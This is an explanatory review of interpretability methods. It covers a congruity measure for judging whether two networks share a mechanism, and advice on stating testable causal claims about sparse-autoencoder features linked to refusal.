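Two circuits can look different and still implement the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them compare two networks without first writing down an algorithm for either.

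Their method creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't belong to the relevant circuit. It then asks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should come out closer about half the time. Let s be the number of times a network's own variant was at least as close, over n rounds with two comparisons each:

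congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the variant is closer in 11 of 20 comparisons, s/n is 1.1 and congruity is 0.9. If it is closer in 19, congruity is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva built 100 networks for each program. Networks running the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

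They then compared several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on the task with John and Mary. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them. This fits earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models.

This is a promising way to tell a real difference in mechanism from a superficial one, but it still requires choosing a level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva say that an interpretation always depends on such a choice, and that trying to do without one leads to pathological definitions. The method also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so an unreliable circuit would produce unreliable variants. Because it measures similarity with linear maps, it could also miss a resemblance that only a non-linear map would reveal.

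### What a causal claim must specify

Joshi and colleagues argue that anyone claiming that a feature causes a model to refuse harmful requests should specify the exact quantity the claim concerns, the interventions that would measure it, and the explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. A testable version of the claim might be that setting feature 900 of a particular SAE to zero lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 40% on 1,000 specified requests.

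Researchers should state which SAE they used as part of the claim, because Cho and colleagues found that different SAEs can lead to different answers. If the claim is about a group of features or neurons, researchers should also state how they chose the group. The type of intervention matters just as much, since Sarkar and Deka got different results when they replaced activations than when they set them to zero. Many SAE experiments also replace the network's activations with an imperfect reconstruction, so the comparison run should contain the same reconstruction error.

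Joshi and colleagues compare indistinguishable explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if every harmful request in an experiment is also rude, the experiment cannot show whether a feature responds to harm or to rudeness. Adding polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones would distinguish the two explanations.

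Joshi and colleagues also say that claims about what a model would have done on a particular prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong when a researcher can rerun the same network on the same prompt with one activation changed. The rerun shows what the change would have done, but it doesn't show that the activation means "harmful" or that the result will hold for other prompts.

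Measuring the effect of removing a feature also doesn't establish what the feature does. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts singing immediately, whereas permanent damage disrupts it only temporarily. Sudden silencing removes the region's own contribution but also disturbs other regions. Similarly, if removing a feature makes a model refuse less often, the feature might detect harmful requests or trigger the refusal itself, or its removal might disrupt later layers. One way to help distinguish these explanations is to ask the model whether a request is harmful. If the feature detects harm, removing it should also change the model's answer.

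Hu and colleagues recommend testing the choice of level by comparing it with neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds an important neuron can check whether the rest of the layer still supports the behaviour without it, and one who finds an important feature or group can check whether a few neurons are enough to support the behaviour. For the refusal claim, the researcher would compare feature 900 with its strongest neurons, a group of related features and random directions of the same size, using the same requests and types of intervention. If five neurons predict the changes in refusal as well as feature 900 does, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the feature.
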